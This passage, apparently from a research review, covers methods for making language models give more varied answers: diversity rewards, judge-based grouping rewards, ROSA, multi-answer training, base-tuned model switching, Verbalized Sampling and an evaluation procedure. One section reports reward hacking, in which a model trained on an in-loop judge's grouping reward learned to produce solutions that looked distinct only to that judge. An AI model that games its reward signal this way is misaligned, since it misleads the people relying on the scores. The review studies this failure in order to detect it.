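DIVER did raise the scores it was rewarding. Textual diversity, which is based on how few phrases two solutions share, rose between steps 25 and 100 of training while the number of approaches declined. To explain this, Lee and colleagues split the change in the average distance between solutions into three parts:

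change = s · Δd_same + (1 − s) · Δd_diff + Δs · (d_same − d_diff)

Here s is the share of pairs that use the same approach, d_same is the average distance for those pairs, d_diff is the average distance for pairs that use different approaches, and Δ marks a change. Quantities without a Δ are averages of the two points in time. If a model adopted new approaches, s would fall and the last part would raise the score. But 80.6% of the gain came from the first part, because solutions that used the same approach grew further apart.

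This percentage depends partly on how many pairs share an approach. If 80% of pairs do and the distance within every pair grows by 0.1, same-approach pairs account for 80% of the gain. The percentage shows that the score could rise without new approaches, but it doesn't show that wording changed more within approaches than between them.

The equations give clearer evidence. Equational diversity rose sharply within groups of four solutions that all used one approach, but changed little within groups that had two solutions from each of two approaches. The model had mostly learned to write the same method with different equations.

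### Using a judge's groups as the reward

If phrases and equations are poor measures of approach, an LLM judge can instead group the solutions by approach, and training can reward the rarer ones. Lee and colleagues tried this with the 3B model. Calling GPT-5.2 throughout training would have been expensive, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the in-loop judge, which set the reward. GPT-5.2 was the held-out judge, used only to check the results.

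Their main formula gives each correct solution a diversity reward of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group. If sixteen solutions form one group, each earns 1/4, for a total of 4. If they form four groups of four, each earns 1/2, for a total of 8. Groups of 13, 1, 1 and 1 earn a total of only 6.6, so the formula rewards even splits as well as more groups. It also creates an incentive to mislead the judge, because the total rises from 4 to 5.7 if the judge mistakes one approach for two and splits the sixteen solutions into two groups of eight.

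They also tried 1/n, which gives every group the same total reward regardless of size, and a smoothed version of the square root, √(3/(n + 2)), which reduces the advantage of very small groups. Only correct solutions could earn these rewards.

| Training of the 3B model | In-loop judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Reward of 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
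| Smoothed square root | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Reward of 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

According to the held-out judge, all three rewards left the model with fewer approaches than GRPO did. With 1/√n, the number of approaches fell from its starting value by 18% under the in-loop judge and by 38% under the held-out judge. Before training, the held-out judge counted more approaches than the in-loop judge, but within the first few steps it counted fewer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that looked different only to the judge that rewarded it.

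Even under the in-loop judge, 1/√n ended slightly below GRPO, 1/n about level with it, and only the smoothed version clearly above it. The gap between the two judges' scores is the sign of cheating, and anyone looking only at the in-loop scores would have concluded that the rewards were merely ineffective.

Each reward was tested in only one run, but the shortfall of 0.21 to 0.28 from the three-run GRPO average is more than twice the standard deviation of those runs. A third judge would make the result more secure, because another judge does not always confirm a low score from GPT-5.2. For the model trained with textual DIVER, GPT-5.2 counted 1.519 approaches and Claude counted 1.756. The published Claude scores do not include the three models trained with judge rewards.

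*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better outcome from a similar reward. The method multiplies the usual GRPO signal, which is based on how far an attempt's score is from the average, by 1/f^α. Here f is the number of attempts an LLM judge puts in the same group, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With enough attempts per problem, models trained this way solved more mathematics and physics problems than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

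They also checked the methods by hand. For 20 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong school students, they listed the methods used in published human solutions and checked which ones appeared in the correct solutions from 32 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model covered more of these methods than the starting model on 4 problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five.

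This check does not show that the reward preserves more methods than training on correctness alone, because Hu and colleagues did not count methods for a model trained that way. They also fixed the number of attempts rather than the number of correct solutions. A model that gets 12 of its 32 attempts right has more chances to show a second method than one that gets 4 right, even if both favour the same method equally strongly.

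The rewards also work differently when every attempt at a problem is correct. The GRPO signal is then 0 for each one, so multiplying it by a rarity weight has no effect. The bonus that Lee and colleagues used would still favour attempts the judge labelled rare, which may leave more room for cheating. Neither study tested this explanation.

Researchers can limit a judge's discretion by naming the methods in advance. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) does this for industrial optimization. It rewards correct programs for spreading across three named strategies and, within each strategy, for running in different ways. The drawback is that the reward has no category for strategies outside those three.

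### When several approaches help

People often have a model attempt a problem several times and then combine or choose between the answers. To see whether varied approaches help, Lee and colleagues gave models written plans for different approaches and generated solutions from each plan. They compared equal-sized sets of solutions that drew on one, two or four plans. The table shows the share of problems for which the majority vote of 16 solutions was correct, and the share for which at least one of the 16 was correct.

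| Model | Vote, one approach | Vote, four approaches | Any correct, one approach | Any correct, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 71.6% | 83.9% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with its own plans | 67.4% | 69.8% | 84.6% | 86.7% |

GPT-5.2 wrote the plans for the first three rows. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, the gains were less than half as large. Having a reward model pick the best of the 16 solutions also worked better with four approaches, but that gain could have been due to chance when GPT-4o-mini wrote the plans.

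Mixing approaches helps partly because it protects against choosing a bad one. Suppose one approach leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and another 10%. If both solutions come from one approach chosen at random, at least one is correct 59% of the time on average. Using each approach once raises this to 91%. Someone who knew which approach was better could use it twice and reach 99%. Variety is therefore most valuable when nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

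To benefit much from learning different approaches, a model must also be able to carry them out. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on examples that solved each problem in three different ways, and another on examples that presented one approach in three formats. On problems where the model could execute several approaches, the first copy's accuracy was 11.7 percentage points higher. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could execute the alternative approaches, the difference was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.5.

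### Larger models and other subjects

Lee and colleagues studied only mathematics. They used the existing diversity methods to train models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they tested the judge rewards only on the 3-billion-parameter model. A larger model might find new approaches more easily, or it might be better at exploiting the judge.

Larger models still miss many human methods, even when asked for variety. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 competition problems in as many ways as they could. Human solutions on a website for mathematics enthusiasts contained 217 strategies for these problems. Each model found between 110 and 184 valid strategies, although all four solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for a single solution. Together, the models also found 50 valid strategies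 that were not in the human collection.

On 20 of the problems, the strongest model recovered 39 of 55 human strategies after three runs. The human collection pools the work of many people, so a single model could fall short of it without being less flexible than a single person. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare models before and after training, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the gap.

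Programming shows a similar pattern. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems. They used embeddings trained to recognize similar algorithms to calculate a Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct solutions. The most varied model scored 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human programmers, even though the median problem had only 25 human solutions. Fourteen distinct algorithms among about 25 programs seems too many, so the score probably also reflects differences in coding style. The scores may therefore overstate how much more people vary their algorithms than models do.

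## Can a system be made more diverse without rewarding a single diversity score?

A model trained on a diversity score can often raise the score without making its answers differ in ways that matter. Some researchers therefore leave out the score and instead train the model for several possible users at once, train it to list several answers, or change how it generates text. These methods still depend on a judgement about which differences matter, though that judgement is harder to see.

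### Uncertainty about what the user wants

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each answer one reward, so a model can do as well as possible by always repeating the best answer. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that variety makes sense when nobody knows exactly what the user wants. Their method, ROSA, uses several possible rewards, each with a probability, and scores a set of n answers together. For each possible reward, only the best answer in the set counts:

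score = Σ ρₖ · max(Rₖ(answer 1), ..., Rₖ(answer n))

Here Rₖ is one possible reward and ρₖ is its probability.

Suppose people ask for the most important consideration in deciding whether to close the city centre to cars. Half of them care about health and half about trade, and the prompt doesn't indicate which group a person is in. An answer about clean air is worth 1 to the health group and 0 to the trade group, and an answer about lost trade is worth the reverse. A compromise that mentions both briefly is worth 0.6 to everyone.

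| Two answers | Best for health | Best for trade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air, clean air | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Compromise, compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean air, lost trade | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training on the average reward would always favour the compromise. ROSA favours the mixed pair, but the model writes its answers independently and can't guarantee that they will differ. Its best strategy here is to give each specialized answer 40% of the time and the compromise 20%, which scores 0.76. Someone who reads only one answer then gets 0.52 on average, less than the 0.6 from a model that always compromises. The method therefore suits people who will look at several answers.

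GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if the possible rewards are equally likely and a different answer satisfies each one, the best model gives those answers equally often. For unequal probabilities, they derive the best share of each answer:

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) · ρᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ ρⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

Here k is the number of preferences that the model serves at all, starting with the most common. Applying the formula to the earlier example of residents' views shows how much the size of the set matters:

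| | Full closure | No closure | Weekends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents who want it | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Best mix for sets of two | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Best mix for sets of eight | 47% | 32% | 21% |

The model leaves out the rarest view with sets of two, but gives it four times its real share with sets of eight. Set size, a seemingly technical setting, therefore helps determine whether the model matches public opinion or covers the range of views.

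In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write number sequences, using two opposite rewards. One rewarded sequences with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded sequences that did not match. The rewards cancelled out on average, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, even with a diversity bonus. With ROSA, it learned to write both kinds. In another experiment, eight judges rewarded answers to mathematics problems, but only six, three or one of them had the correct answer, depending on the setup. ROSA worked better with the unreliable judges than ordinary training did.

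They also object that diversity bonuses can favour worse models. Suppose A and B are perfect answers and C is worthless. DARLING's reward multiplies an answer's quality by the share of other answers that differ from it, so a model that always gives A scores 0, while one that gives A half the time and C half the time scores 0.25. Under ROSA, with sets of four answers and a reward equally likely to be for A or for B, the same models score 0.5 and 0.47, which is the right order. But ROSA can still favour a worse model, although GX-Chen and colleagues suggest it avoids the problem completely. A model that gives A half the time, B a tenth of the time and C otherwise scores 0.64, more than the model that always gives A. ROSA's advantage is that a worthless answer never adds to the score, whereas under DARLING it can increase the reward for good answers.

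In ROSA, the list of possible rewards determines what counts as a difference. In a third experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on mathematics with four rewards, each for correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly medium-length answers, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. One published short answer simplifies (1 + 2i)6 − 3i in 196 characters. The long one takes 4,245 characters, repeats the same calculation several times and explains why complex numbers are important. The rewards described variety of length, and the model provided it. Similarly, if the rewards for the city centre covered only air, safety and trade, training would not encourage the model to mention access for disabled residents.

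### Several answers in one response

Training can also reward a list of answers instead of a single answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have a model reason about a question once and then give K answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list, and it drops to 0 if any two are the same.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to suggest three diagnoses for a patient or write three programs for a task. The table compares this model with one they trained to give a single answer.

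| | Diagnoses: correct | Distinct | First correct | Programs: correct | Distinct | First correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.62 | 50% | 0.98 | 2.09 | 29% |
| Trained for one, asked for three | 0.67 | 0.99 | 42% | 0.95 | 1.93 | 35% |
| Trained for three | 0.79 | 1.00 | 42% | 1.35 | 2.98 | 49% |

The figures for programs are counts out of three, and the figures for distinct diagnoses are shares. Puri and colleagues describe the score for correct diagnoses as both a count and a share, so the order of the scores is clearer than their size. Asking for three diagnoses was enough to make nearly all of them distinct, and training mainly made more of them correct. Training also made the first diagnosis less accurate, although it improved the first answer for programs. Three diagnoses in one response took 677 tokens on average, compared with 1,191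 for three separate responses.

Here, what counts as a different answer depends on the test for duplicates and the set of correct answers, and both can be wrong. For one patient, the models' answers included both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same condition. Programs count as distinct if their syntax trees differ. In one example, the task was to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three "distinct" programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in how they store the text. The third uses a different method, counting digits by repeated division, but it counts 0 as having no digits and so would wrongly report that 0 and 7 have different numbers of digits.

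For another patient, who was coughing up blood and had sudden chest pain, the model first suggested a pulmonary embolism, a well-known cause of both. This answer received no credit because it was not on the reference list, although acid reflux was.

Puri and colleagues also trained a version that gives a probability with each answer and loses reward for the squared gap between that probability and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not). For diagnoses, this reduced the average gap between the stated and actual chance that a list contained a correct answer from 0.13 to 0.02. It worked less well for trivia questions with missing information, where the model's three probabilities tended to add up to 1 even though fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer.

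If examples of the desired variety already exist, a model can learn from them. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide how often two of a model's answers match by how often two human answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half the order-2 effective number of answers that people have. For three of the four models they tested on survey questions, the median ratio started between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human responses, it was close to 1 for all four. For computer programs, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

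This approach needs many examples from the right population, and you can't tell from the ratio whether the model learned the right answers. If 75% of residents support closure and 75% of a model's answers oppose it, the ratio is exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the match rates must agree when the two distributions are close enough, but the rates can also agree when the distributions are far apart.

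### Switching between two versions of a model

A base model usually gives more varied but worse answers than its tuned version. Ten answers from the base version of Llama-3-8B formed 8.13 groups on average and had a quality score of 1.28, while ten from the tuned version formed 2.58 groups and scored 7.62. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced base-aligned collaboration (BACo), which switches between the two versions as it writes.

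Under the best-performing rule, the tuned model writes the next token if its most likely choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the next word if the probability of its own most likely token is below a chosen threshold, meaning that many continuations are plausible. If the probability isn't below the threshold, the tuned model writes the word. A higher threshold gives the base model more of the text, so a user can adjust the variety without retraining.

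To compare methods, Wang and colleagues vary each method's settings, plot diversity against quality and measure the area under the curve. The table shows average areas on NoveltyBench, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model alone | 0.273 | 0.128 |
| Random switching | 0.493 | 0.409 |
| Switching by probability only | 0.433 | 0.397 |
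| Switching by probability and punctuation | 0.495 | 0.452 |

Wang and colleagues say the gains from random switching were mostly in wording, and on one measure of meaning it produced none of the best trade-offs. Measured by area, however, it also achieved most of the gain in meaning, and it beat the rule based on probability alone. Most of the benefit may therefore come from mixing in the base model at all, with the switching rule adding less. Switching between two tuned models did not help.

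Four annotators compared the variety of content in answers from BACo and the tuned model. They preferred BACo's for 77% of NoveltyBench prompts and 58% of prompts from real conversations, though they agreed only modestly with each other. They also rated the quality of BACo's NoveltyBench answers at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model's, although the automatic quality scores were almost equal. Some answers stopped too early when Wang and colleagues pushed the threshold far towards diversity.

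BACo relies on the base model for what counts as a difference, and the base model's outputs vary in whatever ways its training text did. Those differences may include useful arguments, but also tone, layout and irrelevant remarks. If online writing about city centres rarely mentions disabled residents, a higher threshold won't do much to make the outputs mention them.

### Asking the model for a distribution

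Users without access to a base model can try to recover some of its variety by prompting. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model for five responses, each with its probability, instead of one. A variant limits the responses to those with a probability below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that tuned models repeat themselves partly because the people who rate answers prefer typical text. They model this preference by adding α times the logarithm of an answer's base-model probability to its reward. If several answers are equally good, preference tuning then changes their shares to:

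tuned share ∝ (base share)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose a base model produces three equally good arguments with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the shares become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The order-2 effective number falls from 2.67 to 2, even though nobody thinks any argument is better than the others.

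In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. That supports the argument, but typical answers may also be clearer or better organized. The bias also can't explain the whole loss of variety. When Zhang and colleagues followed one model through training, the diversity of its poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after it learned from example answers, then to 10.8% after preference tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also cites research that found learning from example answers to be a major source of the loss. With Verbalized Sampling, diversity stayed around 30% through all the later stages.

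People rated the resulting pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five responses | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once, while for poems and stories adding probabilities made more difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding probabilities helped little on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, the prompt format mattered more than the probabilities. Adding probabilities lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% with one format and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% with another.

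Quality can also fall. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling lowered GPT-5.4's judged quality from 89.7 to 85.2, and *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that stories shrank to single sentences unless the prompt set a length.

The most practical evidence for Verbalized Sampling comes from training data and does not depend on any diversity score. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, then trained smaller models on them. Before this training, the smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8%. After it, the average was 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

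With Verbalized Sampling, the model interprets from the prompt what counts as a separate response, so "five responses" could mean five arguments or five phrasings of one. The probabilities it gives with those responses are also hard to interpret. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. This measures how much people write about a state, and for a political question, how much people write about a view could differ greatly from how many people hold it. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) also cites research on rock–paper–scissors in which models' choices did not match the probabilities they had stated.

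Stating the intended differences explicitly can make a system's answers more diverse. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) have a model first write varied outlines, which specify features such as perspective, tone and focus, and then write one answer from each. Across five tasks and four models, this produced more varied answers than methods such as Verbalized Sampling, at similar quality. What counts as a difference is now set in the outlines, which people can inspect. If the outlines for the city centre differ only in tone, the answers may still make the same arguments.

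### An evaluation procedure

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines results from separate studies, and some of its steps have better support than others.

1. Name the purpose and the unit of difference before choosing a measure. People who write prompts for a living told the researchers behind *Beyond One Output* (2026) that some tasks, such as stating facts, need consistency, while others, such as creative writing, benefit from variety. The results that Jain and colleagues got with guided judges support part of this step, though less clearly for creative writing.

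2. Keep at least one measure out of training. Lee and colleagues tested this directly in mathematics, where the held-out judge found a much larger loss of approaches than the judge that set the reward. It also makes sense to keep a measure out of the choice of prompts, thresholds and switching rules, because picking the highest-scoring of many settings can exploit a measure's errors too. The studies of BACo and Verbalized Sampling did not test this.

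3. Separate variation within kinds from variation between them. Suppose two answers about the city centre are 0.2 apart if they share an argument and 0.6 apart if they don't. The original eight answers then have a mean distance of 0.49. Rewording them until answers with the same argument are 0.4 apart raises the mean to 0.54. Replacing one clean-air answer with one about disabled access raises it only to 0.53, although this is the only change that adds an argument. Lee and colleagues used such a split to show that a rising score can come mostly from variation within approaches. Zhang, Xin and Zhong make a related split, between variation that comes from the outlines and variation that remains when the outline is fixed. Both splits are only as good as the kinds or outlines they start from.

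4. Report quality separately, and have people check some of it. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that raw diversity is misleading when many outputs are poor. A combined score has the opposite problem, since better answers can raise it while variety falls. The gap between human and automatic ratings of BACo's answers shows that an automatic quality score may not be enough.

5. Check again, on the trained system's own outputs, whether the measure agrees with people. A measure that works on ordinary answers can fail on answers that training has pushed towards its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues came close to this check when they compared an LLM judge with people after DQO training, but they did not measure agreement before training, so nobody can tell whether training had weakened it.
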